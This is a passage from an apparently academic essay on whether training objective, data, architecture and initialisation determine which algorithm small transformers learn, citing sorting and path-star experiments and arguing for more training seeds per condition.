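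SP-RW's continued dependence on direction tokens is unsurprising, because the network was fine-tuned and could adapt its old mechanism to the new walks. The dependence is therefore little evidence of which strategy the same objective would produce in a network trained from scratch.

### Whether the objective and data set the odds

Someone who considers the objective or the data the most important factor can accept that chance decides which algorithm a model learns in a single run. They can still argue that this factor determines how often models learn each algorithm across many runs.

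There is good evidence that training data affects how often models learn each algorithm. Gatmiry and colleagues found that nearly all their sorting networks were single-stage with numbers from 1 to 64, while most were two-stage with numbers from 1 to 512. They suggest that a larger range makes neighbouring numbers harder for one attention layer to distinguish. Frydenlund's path-star results are also consistent with an effect of data, since some transformers learned the task more often when the training graphs reappeared with different goals.

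The odds of learning each algorithm also depend on the architecture and initialisation, which engineers choose. Increasing the initial parameters of one layer by 30 per cent raised the share of two-stage sorting networks from 26 to 100 per cent. Increasing the network's width lowered the share, from 100 per cent at a width of 32 to zero at 80. Anyone claiming that certain data favour a certain algorithm therefore needs to specify the architecture and initialisation.

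There is less evidence that the objective determines how likely a network is to learn each algorithm. Neither Gatmiry and colleagues nor Li and colleagues varied the objective, and Ahuja and colleagues ran only five networks per combination on English questions. Repeating the sorting or bracket experiments with several objectives and a hundred seeds for each would take little compute, because the networks are small.

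If the claim is about how likely a network is to learn a strategy, researchers also need enough training runs to estimate that likelihood. Suppose a network is equally likely to learn strategy A or strategy B under either of two objectives. If a researcher trains one network with each objective, the two networks will learn different strategies half the time, even though the choice of objective doesn't affect the odds.

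A handful of runs can also fail to produce one of the possible solutions. If each run has a 26 per cent chance of producing a two-stage network, the original rate for the sorting networks, five runs would produce none about 22 per cent of the time. It takes ten runs to bring that below 5 per cent.
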